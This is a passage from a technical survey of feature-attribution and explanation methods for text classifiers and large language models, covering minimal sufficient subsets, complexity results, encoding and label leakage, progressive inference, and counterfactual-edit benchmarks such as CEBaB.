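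The theorems don't rule out asking the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether DrQA would answer differently about the Panthers than about the Broncos can change the name and run the model again. For a numerical feature, one can try random values within the range of interest. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit, then $n$ random trials in a range of width $\delta$ detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

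$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 percent. Direct questions therefore take few runs when someone already has a specific change in mind, but many when used to search for unknown problems.

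*Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator*, a paper on stock-market networks, cites work showing that people can also manipulate LIME and SHAP into giving misleading explanations.

### What scores reveal about the data

People also use importance scores to learn which words go with a label in general, but a score that is right about the model can still mislead them about this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. A model can use a suppressor to cancel noise in another variable. The 12 uninformative features in the artificial dataset of Hooker and colleagues are suppressors of this kind, and their scores don't show that they predict the label by themselves.

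Another limit applies when two features are interchangeable in the data. One classifier might recognise "Hong Kong" by "Hong" and an equally accurate one by "Kong". A ranking that stays the same for both classifiers must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that a stable ranking of such a pair can be faithful at most half the time. Giving every feature the same score avoids the conflict only by providing no information about what either model uses. Someone who wants to explain a single classifier can accept rankings that change from one classifier to the next.

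### One decision, millions of minimal portions

A minimal sufficient portion is a set of features rather than a list of scores, but one decision can have many of them. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that recognises Cattleya orchids through a short series of yes/no questions. One plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the base of an older one. Fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are enough for the label "Cattleya", whatever the other features are. Having one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth is also enough, and removing any feature from either set would make that set insufficient.

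Here, the remaining features are "enough" only if the label stays the same for every possible value of the missing features. This is stricter than progressive padding, which tests only one filler.

The number of minimal portions can grow extremely fast. Take a tree that asks six questions on every path, with a different feature for each of its 63 questions. Each of the 32 questions at the bottom leads to "positive" for one answer and "negative" for the other, and the input has the positive answer to all 32. A minimal portion that includes the top feature needs only a minimal portion of the branch that the input follows. Without the top feature, it needs a minimal portion of both branches. If $N_k$ is the number of minimal portions for a tree with $k$ levels, then

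$$N_k = N_{k-1} + N_{k-1}^2, \qquad N_1 = 1.$$

This gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, for six levels, 3,263,442.

Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of minimal portions can be exponential in the number of features, even for shallow trees, and that the number of portions of the smallest size can be too. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 minimal portions, and the two they show differ in many pixels.

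*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives an upper limit of roughly $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal portions for an arbitrary classifier with $n$ features. Suppose a 44-word note contains only alarming words, and a classifier labels it "immediate" if at least 22 of them are present. Any 22 words form a minimal portion, so there are about 2.1 trillion. Carter and colleagues' method would report two, because the subsets it collects share no words.

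Showing someone only one minimal portion therefore means choosing among them, and the search order usually determines the choice. Audemard and colleagues suggest also reporting which features belong to every minimal portion and which belong to at least one. Both sets are quick to compute for a decision tree. For the orchid, only sympodial growth belongs to every minimal portion. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that a feature belongs to every minimal portion exactly when changing it alone can change the label. Probably no single word in the stroke note meets this condition.

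### The difficulty of finding the smallest portion

Finding the smallest portion by trying every subset is slow because there are so many, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid most of that work for every classifier. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are quick to check and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. A coNP-complete problem is similarly hard, because a fast algorithm for either kind of problem would give one for the other. The remaining classes in the table are widely believed to be harder still.

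| What the kept features must guarantee | Checking one portion of a neural network's input | Finding a smallest portion |
|---|---|---|
| The same label with one fixed filler | One model run | NP-complete |
| The same label for every allowed replacement | coNP-complete for yes/no features | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| The same label with at least a chosen probability | Requires counting replacements, which is #P-complete for yes/no features | NP$^{PP}$-hard |

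*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for checking. A coNP-complete check requires proving that no counterexample exists among what may be exponentially many candidates. For a simple linear classifier, both checking a portion and finding a smallest one are fast under the strict definition. For a decision tree, checking is fast, but finding a smallest portion is already NP-complete.

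*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves the results for finding a smallest portion. It also shows that, with a fixed filler, it is NP-hard to guarantee a portion within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest size, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Reporting the whole text is always within a factor of $n$, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that for every network. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves a similar result for the probabilistic version, even when the model is a decision tree.

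These results describe the worst case. A search may often find the smallest portion for a trained sentiment classifier, because a few strong words determine its output on most reviews. But without further knowledge of the classifier, there is no general shortcut for confirming that no shorter portion exists.

#### What greedy search guarantees

Greedy search tries dropping each feature in turn and leaves it out if the remaining features are still sufficient. Under the strict definition, adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. One pass therefore ends with a set that contains no smaller sufficient set, although a different sufficient set may have fewer features. In the orchid example, the search ends with the three-feature portion if it tries dropping fragrance first, and with the two-feature portion if it starts with the leaves.

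This guarantee fails with a fixed filler, because adding a word to a sufficient portion can make it insufficient, as when "dull" is added to "great". It also fails for the probabilistic version. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, for decision trees, it is computationally hard to find even a sufficient portion that contains no smaller sufficient one.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that the guarantee holds again when the explanation is for all inputs together. Keeping one more feature can lower the probability that the label stays the same for a particular input, but it can't lower the average of that probability over all inputs. Greedy search then works for any model if the inputs come from a fixed dataset. This suits tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. It is less useful for text,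 where the fifth token is a different word each time, and it doesn't explain any single decision.

### Which inputs count

"Every possible replacement" has no meaning until someone decides which inputs are possible. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows with a tiny example how much depends on this decision. A system reads two yes/no inputs, and at first only two combinations can occur:

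| First input | Second input | Output | Admitted at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | B | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | A | No |
| 1 | 0 | B | No |

When only the top two rows can occur, either input is enough to determine the output. Allowing the other two rows as well makes the first input necessary and the second useless, even though the system has not changed.

Simas found the same effect in a trained digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Recovering every prediction across all $4^{16}$ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion) required 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ in that block, match on the other 14, and get different labels.

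A different question is which inputs determine the output in every allowed case, not just in one decision. If all combinations of input values are allowed, exactly one smallest set of inputs does this, even when a single decision has trillions of minimal sets that are enough to determine it. That one set can still be hard to find. If a compact circuit defines the system, even checking whether it needs a particular input is coNP-complete.

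The same choice affects explanations of single decisions. *Hard to Explain* (2024) describes a set of pixels that determines the label for every realistic image of a 0 or a 1, but no longer does so when unrealistic images are included. In the two-word collection, "Hong" is enough to determine the label "Asia" as long as "Kong" always follows it. If texts in which another word follows "Hong" are also allowed, "Hong" is no longer enough for the classifier that reads only "Kong". Allowing only ordinary texts makes the sufficient portions of a text shorter, but these portions partly reflect regularities in the texts rather than what the classifier reads.

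### When the selection reveals the label

The words in an explanation can also fail to show why they were selected. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) examines reviews of the form "my day was [adjective] and the movie was [another adjective]". Some reviews end with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the ending determines which adjective describes the movie.

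Suppose positive and negative adjectives are equally common, the two endings are equally common, and the adjectives and ending are independent of one another. An explanation highlights only the adjective that describes the film. In a reversed review, it might highlight "resplendent" from the sentence about the day. Someone who knows only that this adjective is positive should put the chance of a positive review at 75 percent, because the adjective determines whether the review is positive in half the cases and the other half are evenly split. But the explanation highlights this adjective only when the review is reversed, so the actual chance is 100 percent. The extra 25 points come from which word the explanation selected, and the explanation omits the ending that determined the selection.

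Puli and colleagues call this encoding. Let $v$ be the highlighted positions, $a$ the words there and $E_v = 1$ the event that the explanation selected exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some highlights that occur, $y$ and $E_v$ are statistically dependent once the words are known. The selection then adds information:

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \ne P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

Here $y$ can be the true label or, for someone explaining a model, the label that the model gives.

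A search for a sufficient portion could easily do the same. A classifier would probably classify the word "resplendent" alone as positive, so the search could return only that word and leave out the instruction that made it relevant.

#### Tests for encoding

ROAR can't detect this problem. If it masks the adjective that describes the film, the rest of the review contains no information about the label, so the incomplete explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen with ROAR and a similar test called FRESH.

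EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced, does better. It measures how well the highlighted words predict the label without the information in the selection, using the average logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But an encoding explanation can still beat one that doesn't encode. Their own test, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty:

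$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a).$$

The last term is the mutual information, averaged over explanations, between the label and whether the explanation selects those positions, given the words there. It is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in the experiments, the invented reviews give these scores:

| Highlighted words | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
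|---|---|---|---|
| The film's adjective and the ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the film's adjective | −0.29 | 0.22 | −4.60 |
| Always the ending alone | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The ending alone is a useless explanation, but it involves no encoding, so STRIPE-X ranks it above the adjective. A high penalty makes STRIPE-X good at detecting encoding but less suitable as a general measure of explanation quality. STRIPE-X also uses trained models to estimate the probabilities, and errors in those estimates can change the result.

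Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to classify such reviews and select the important words. They told it to include every word that had influenced the selection. In more than 70 percent of cases, it selected the film's adjective and left out the ending. The five most common selections had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, and any explanation without encoding should score at least −0.69, which is well above that.

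Trained selection methods can also encode the label in their choice of inputs. Puli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some of these methods explained handwritten digits by selecting a black background pixel, whose position predicted the digit with more than 90 percent accuracy. One encoding that Hsia and colleagues used to pass EVAL-X selected only ten tokens per film review, chosen by how strongly each was associated with the predicted label. The evaluator recovered that label 83.7 percent of the time.

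#### Label leakage

A related problem arises when an explanation method receives the true label. Suppose half of all reviews that say "dull plot but great acting" are positive. A method that explains the true label highlights "great acting" in the positive ones and "dull plot" in the negative ones. Anyone who sees the highlights can predict every one of these labels correctly, although the full text alone allows predictions no better than chance.

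*Don't be fooled* (2023) calls this label leakage and proves that it can occur with methods that explain one label at a time, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A few highlighted features can then predict the label better than the whole input, which inflates any score based on prediction. Explaining the classifier's predicted label avoids giving away the true one, but the highlights can still leave out the evidence for other labels, as short sufficient portions do.

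## Do the methods work on large language models used as classifiers?

Researchers developed most of these methods on models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once and are trained on one labelling task. Most large language models instead process text from left to right and are trained to predict the next token. A developer can make such a model classify by attaching a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a probability for each label, and training it on labelled examples. Alternatively, a user can write a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and read the answer.

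| Set-up | What an investigator can measure |
|---|---|
| Trained classification head | The probability of every label |
| Prompt, with access to token probabilities | The probability that the next token is "positive", "negative" or anything else |
| Prompt, with access to text only | The answer |

Leave-one-out, LIME and the searches for sufficient portions work as before on a language model with a classification head. If the model is instead prompted to answer with a label, the investigator has to choose how to measure the label's probability, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't labels. Suppose it gives "positive" 0.80, "negative" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.15. After the investigator removes a word, these become 0.48, 0.03 and 0.49, perhaps because the model is now more likely to begin its answer with "The" or with a request for the full review. The word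 scores 0.32 if the investigator uses the drop in the raw probability of "positive", but 0 if they use the change in its share of the two labels' combined probability, which is still 94 percent.

### Turning a text answer into a number

Some companies let users see only the text a model writes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) handles this with scalarizers, functions that turn an output text into a number. Its framework, MExGen, can then apply leave-one-out or variants of LIME and Shapley values to that number.

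If token probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer. Let $y$ be that answer, $\ell$ its length in tokens and $x'$ the altered input. Then

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x').$$

For a label that is one token long, the score is the logarithm of the label's probability. If the model returns only text, the scalarizer compares the new answer with the original one. It can use BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning using a BERT-like model, or a separate model that estimates whether one answer implies the other.

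Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these scalarizers on summarization and question answering, but not on classification. They found that rankings based on log-probability did well whichever scalarizer they used for evaluation, so they recommend log-probability where possible. Among the text-only options, BERTScore gave the rankings most similar to those from log-probability. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought BERTScore, rather than log-probability, explained the model better. This is evidence of plausibility, since the participants couldn't see how the model produced its summaries.

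Comparing output texts works much less well when the answer is a single word. After a removal, the label either stays the same or changes, and the text doesn't show how close an unchanged label came to changing. In the stroke note, for example, every word would score zero. An investigator would have to remove many words at once, as LIME does, and count how often the label stays the same.

### Progressive inference

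A classification head offers a much quicker way to test shortened texts. In a left-to-right model, the internal state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, use this to get a prediction for every opening of a text from one run:

1. Run the model once on the full text.
2. Apply the classification head at every position instead of only the last. At position $i$, it gives the prediction for the first $i$ tokens.
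3. Score each token by the change in the prediction when the model reaches it.

If $p_i$ is the raw score for the chosen label after $i$ tokens, the token's importance is

$$\phi_i = p_i - p_{i-1}.$$

This amounts to progressive padding from the right in a single run. Kariyappa and colleagues treat each $p_i$ as an approximation of the output for a text with the words after token $i$ masked. The value is exact for a text that ends at token $i$, provided the classifier normally reads its label from the last token.

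For the classifier that adds up evidence, the log-odds after each word of "dull plot but great acting" are −1.5, −1.7, −1.7, 0.3 and 0.8, so the differences correctly recover each word's contribution. When words interact, the result depends on their order. In "not bad", "bad" scores +1.2, which is its contribution in one of the two orders that its Shapley value averages. In a review with the interchangeable insults "awful" and "terrible", the first gets the whole score. A low score late in a text may therefore mean only that earlier words had already determined most of the prediction.

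#### Several passes

The multi-pass version tests more varied sets of words. It replaces randomly chosen words with "..." and runs the model again, which gives a prediction for every prefix of the masked text. If masking a six-word text leaves only the first, third and fourth words, the run gives predictions for three sets: the first word alone, the first and third, and all three. Leaving the fifth and sixth words unmasked adds two more sets without another run.

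The method collects these predictions, discards those for repeated sets and fits a weighted sum to the rest, as KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP needs sets of different sizes in particular proportions, which the openings of masked texts don't naturally provide. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore calculate how often to draw each kind of mask, and correct the remaining mismatch with weights. The resulting scores approximate Shapley values.

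#### Results

They tested both versions on seven classification tasks, using GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. For 500 texts per task, they started from a fully masked text and restored the words or sentences from highest score to lowest. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the correct label for four of the tasks. Higher is better, and $n$ is the number of words or sentences.

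| Method | Extra computation, in model runs | Film reviews | News topics | Emotion in tweets | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0.855 | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.699 |
| Last-layer attention | 0 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.715 | 0.781 |
| Progressive inference, one pass | 0 | 0.951 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.903 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| Integrated Gradients | $2n$ | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
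| KernelSHAP | $2n$ | 0.959 | 0.778 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| Progressive inference, several passes | $2n$ | 0.970 | 0.867 | 0.929 | 0.921 |

The multi-pass version ranked best on all seven tasks. It also ranked best in the second test, where Kariyappa and colleagues restored the lowest-scoring parts first and a smaller area is better. The single-pass version beat the other methods that need little computation on five of the seven tasks in both tests. Kariyappa and colleagues report a reduction of up to 57.5 percent in the second test, but their figures of 0.337 for KernelSHAP and 0.214 for their own method give a reduction of 36.5 percent.

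The test masks words, so it favours methods that also mask words over those that use gradients or attention. The comparison with KernelSHAP is fairer, because both methods mask words and had the same number of runs. Most of the advantage probably comes from getting many predictions out of each run. Drawing masks in the calculated proportions instead of KernelSHAP's usual ones changed the area by at most 0.016.

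#### Is a cut-off text in-distribution?

A left-to-right model is pretrained to predict the next token at every point in a text, so it has seen a huge number of unfinished sentences. This is an advantage over BERT, for which a text with most of its words masked is unusual. But the classification head normally learns only from the last token of each training text, so its training doesn't determine what it should output after a fragment like "dull plot but". Some training texts do stop mid-sentence, because Kariyappa and colleagues truncated those that were too long for the model.

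A cut-off text is therefore in-distribution for the language model but often not for the head. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume masked inputs are valid, and that the error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model. The assumption is harder to defend for the multi-pass version, because few ordinary texts contain "..." in place of random words. A developer could train the head at every position with the label of the full text, but the explanation would then describe the retrained model, as with Counterfactual Training.

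The order of the input also matters. For the task of deciding whether a document supports a claim, Kariyappa and colleagues put the claim first so that the model could evaluate it while processing the document. If the document had come first, the model could not have evaluated the claim until it reached the end of the document. Prompted models have a similar problem because the question often follows the text. Halfway through a review, such a model predicts the review's next word instead of a label. An investigator could add the question after each opening section of the text and reuse the computation for that section, so that each test would only need to process the question.

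### Making long inputs affordable

Reusing computation is also one of the three techniques in Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT. On average, half of the text comes before the removed sentence, so reusing the computation for that half should halve the work without changing the scores. In practice, it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast.

Another technique is to score paragraphs before sentences. For a prompt with 100 sentences in 20 paragraphs of equal length, ordinary leave-one-out makes 100 runs on 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences in total. The faster method removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the four with the highest scores, and then runs leave-one-out on those 20 sentences alone. It processes 2,280 sentences, so it is about 4.3 times as fast.

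AttriBoT can also run the removals on a smaller model from the same family, which calculates how likely the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. For Llama with 70 billion parameters, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. It is safer to let the small model make a shortlist and have the large one score it again. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85 percent of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

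At its fastest, the combined system took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write the answer. But Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy by how closely it matched exact leave-one-out scores, so it shares the weaknesses of leave-one-out, such as low scores for redundant evidence. They tested only question answering, where a few sentences usually contain the answer, although they expect the results to carry over to other tasks. A small model could be a worse substitute when the large one relies on a shortcut. The LSTM and the CNN trained on beer reviews had almost the same accuracy but needed different words, and two sizes of Llama might differ in the same way.

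MExGen takes a similar approach to long inputs. It scores sentences first and then splits the most important ones into phrases or words, much like hierarchical perturbation but along grammatical boundaries. Its version of LIME makes a fixed number of runs per sentence or word, for example ten, and changes only a few of them at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with PartitionSHAP, which gives one score to each cluster of tokens. They removed up to 20 percent of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and measured the fall in the scalarizer. These are the areas under the resulting curves, where higher is better:

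| | MExGen's LIME | MExGen's leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, short news summaries | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Flan-UL2, short news summaries | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| DistilBart, longer news summaries | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, though sometimes only slightly. Leave-one-out was almost as good for DistilBart, a small summarisation model, so the extra runs may not always be worth it.

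### Replacing words with predicted ones

Many left-to-right models have no mask token, so an investigator may prefer to replace words with other words. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) does this with RoBERTa. It starts with random importance scores and repeatedly replaces a random 30 percent of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions. If the probability of the model's original next token falls, the method raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the others. It stops once the model still ranks the original next token among its three most likely with the lowest-scoring 70 percent of tokens replaced. The remaining 30 percent are then roughly a sufficient portion of the input.

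ReAGent was compared with seven other methods on text generation, using six models from the GPT and OPT families with 350 million to about 7 billion parameters. It had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. However, the metrics used, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, depend partly on how much of the text each method's scores keep.

ReAGent did less well in another test, where each prompt contained an irrelevant sentence and a word such as "Tennessee" that should lead the model to predict "Nashville". For the smallest GPT-2 model, the words ReAGent highlighted included the relevant one 93 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for Integrated Gradients. They were outside the irrelevant sentence 71 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers.

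Realistic replacements mainly saved time. ReAGent took an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, with replacement words from RoBERTa, and more than 3,000 with random words. But random words scored better on Soft-NC for all six models and on Soft-NS for four.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, don't need a second model. Like input marginalization, their method averages over every word that could fill a gap. A left-to-right model can't see what comes after the gap, so they use Bayes' rule to take the later words into account. A replacement $w$ at position $i$ gets the weight

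$$B(w) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i},\, w),$$

which is high if $w$ fits the words before it and makes the words after it likely. The score is the logarithm of the original answer's probability minus the logarithm of its average probability over the replacements. As with "hot" in "hot air balloons", a word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious scores close to zero. The calculation needs the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, and Shilpika and colleagues tried it on only seven prompts, using eight models with fewer than two billion parameters.

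### Two methods that go beyond removal

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine masking with information from inside the model. HETA scores token $i$ as

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i).$$

$K_i$ is how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. $M_i$ is the token's share of the information that reaches the prediction through attention, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

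Pramanik and colleagues add curvature because a confident model's gradients are near zero, a problem called saturation, but its curvature is near zero too. If $p$ is the model's confidence and $z$ its log-odds, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ and the curvature is $-p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.99, both are about 0.01 in size. For a confident classifier, the masking term therefore probably contributes most to the explanation.

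The HETA paper reports that HETA easily beat nine other methods, including progressive inference and ReAGent, but there are problems with the figures. One metric subtracts the share of importance on irrelevant text from the share on relevant text, so it can't exceed 1, yet HETA scores 4.25 to 5.10. Four sets of results for competing methods on GPT-J also match, after rounding, figures that Zhao and Shan published for different methods, averaged over six models. For example, ContextCite's results match those Zhao and Shan gave for gradient times input. The comparison is not good evidence that HETA is better until someone explains these matches.

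Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only text. They train a small network to assign a number, called an energy, that is low for real pairs of prompts and responses and higher for mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen response sentence, so that the remaining sentences have high energy with it. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, but later explanations need none. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt in their experiments, so the new method uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

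To test the method, they had the model write new responses with the selected sentences kept or removed, and measured how strongly each response implied the original sentence. A larger difference between the two results is better. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the difference was 0.108 with the new method, 0.131 with LIME and −0.244 with random selections. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion, it was 0.228 with the new method, 0.250 with LIME and 0.289 when Gemma itself selected the sentences. The new method was therefore slightly less accurate than LIME, but it needed much less computation for many prompts. It works on whole sentences and learns from longer responses, so it would need adapting for a classifier that outputs one word.

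### The instruction is part of the input

A prompted classifier's input includes instructions as well as the text, and both affect the answer. In the tests by Shilpika and colleagues, the word "Question" before a question often had one of the highest scores. One prompt began with the word "Passage", gave a short text about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters answered 1997 but added stray punctuation and a comment about the sentence. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred the ending "entence", as in "Sentence". The answer became more coherent when Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", or even to "Passentence".

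Instructions about style can matter too. Rezaee and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini why people say "half a dozen" and added "Explain like I'm five". Their method attributed 82 percent of one sentence in the answer to that instruction, whereas GPT-4o mini attributed none of it to the instruction when asked to score the prompt. The instruction probably influenced the sentence's wording, but it has little to do with the facts.

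MExGen lets an investigator leave such parts of a prompt unscored. This makes sense for explaining why two reviews got different labels under the same instruction, but it could hide the cause of a mistake when the instruction is at fault, as it partly was with "Passage". Either way, the scores apply only to the instruction used in the test.

### When the model already knows the answer

Large language models learn many facts in training, so deleting a fact from a prompt doesn't necessarily stop the model from using it. A model might still answer 1997 if the date were deleted from the Cassini passage. Leave-one-out would then give the date a low score, which would show that the model didn't need the date, but not whether it used the date when it was there. The same could happen with a review of a famous film, where the model might associate the title alone with a favourable reception.

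Rezaee and colleagues told Llama and Gemma to write short biographies using only the listed facts. After they removed the facts selected for a sentence, the new biography still implied the sentence with an average score of 0.512 for Llama and 0.572 for Gemma. They suggest this is because models can write plausible text from memory, but they didn't test this separately. The remaining facts may also have implied the removed ones. And the measure compares only "implies" with "contradicts" and leaves out "neither", so a biography that no longer mentions the subject could still score about 0.5.

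Stored knowledge also limits what a correct score can show. "Tennessee" may rightly get a high score for the answer "Nashville", but the fact that connects them is in the model, not the prompt. Invented facts, like the password in the test described earlier, avoid this problem. For real texts, an investigator can ask the question without the passage to see whether the model can answer from stored knowledge, or change a date in the passage, such as 1997 to 1995. If the model then answers 1995, it is using the date in the passage.

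### Answers that vary

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different labels. Suppose a model answers "positive" 80 percent of the time for a full review and 70 percent of the time without one word. With 100 answers for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, more than half of the 10-point effect. Leave-one-out on the 44-word stroke note would take 4,500 runs with that many answers per version.

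If the model always chooses the most likely token, this sampling noise disappears, but the investigator sees a change only when the label flips. If token probabilities are available, it's better to keep the original answer fixed and calculate its probability under each altered prompt, as Liu and colleagues and Shilpika and colleagues do. This measures a word's effect without sampling. The explanation can still depend on which answer is chosen, so when Shilpika and colleagues used random sampling, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response.

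## Does an important word reveal a feature inside the model?

Suppose a restaurant review says "Excellent lobster", and masking "excellent" makes a classifier much less confident that the review is positive. The word matters, but the classifier might be using any of several properties of it. "Excellent" expresses praise, is slightly formal, may be more common in reviews of expensive restaurants, and describes the food rather than the service. Masking the word removes all of these properties at once, so the drop in confidence doesn't show which of them the classifier used.

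Two models can depend on the same tokens through different internal features, which are the properties they represent in their activations. For example, one invented classifier adds up praise and criticism, while another ignores opinions and responds only to formal words, perhaps because the positive reviews in its training data were more formal. They give these log-odds of "positive":

| Text | Classifier that uses praise | Classifier that uses formality |
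|---|---|---|
| "excellent lobster" | +2 | +2 |
| "excellent" alone | +2 | +2 |
| "lobster" alone | 0 | 0 |
| Everything masked | 0 | 0 |
| "awesome lobster" | +2 | 0 |
| "execrable lobster" | −2 | +2 |

The two classifiers give the same output for every masked version of "excellent lobster", so no measure based on masking this review can tell them apart, including leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, interactions and minimal sufficient portions. Replacing "excellent" with "awesome" or "execrable" would reveal the difference, but someone first has to suspect that formality matters.

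### Editing one property of a text

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, tested properties in this way on a large scale. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five. Five people checked each edit, and a majority agreed in 99 percent of cases that the aspect had changed as intended.

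If $x$ is a review and $x'$ is the same review with one aspect changed, the effect of the change on the classifier is

$$f(x') - f(x).$$

Both texts are ordinary reviews, so this avoids most of the problems with damaged input. Abraham and colleagues averaged the effects for a BERT classifier that predicts star ratings, and did the same for the ratings people gave:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Rise in people's ratings | Rise in BERT's ratings |
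|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT seems to have learned roughly the right order but to give too much weight to service and ambiance.

These measured effects can serve as the correct answers when testing explanation methods, which have to estimate each effect without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues compared six methods that score concepts, including TCAV and a version of Shapley values, with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of a friendly waiter on the lobster review, the baseline finds a different real review that praises the food, decor and service, then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from its output for the other review. Only two of the six methods matched the baseline on any of three measures of error.

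The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the baseline was given both the change to estimate and predicted labels for every aspect, while several other methods were given neither. The comparison also left out methods that score words. Including leave-one-out would require a rule for combining the scores of "rude" and "waiter" into a score for service.

Human edits are expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues had ChatGPT write them instead (*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, 2023). Across five classifiers, the effects estimated from ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the baseline.

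Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that human edits are an imperfect standard, because nobody knows what the reviewer would have written. They instead built artificial datasets of nurses' interviews, medical forum posts and job applications. Equations determine how the properties of each case affect one another, and GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting values. To change a property, they recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same fictional author and outline.

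Estimates based on edits by language models did badly on this test, with an average error of 0.55. They ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 49 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method found similar existing texts with the help of a model trained on the task. Its average error was 0.34, and it ranked the effects correctly 74 percent of the time.

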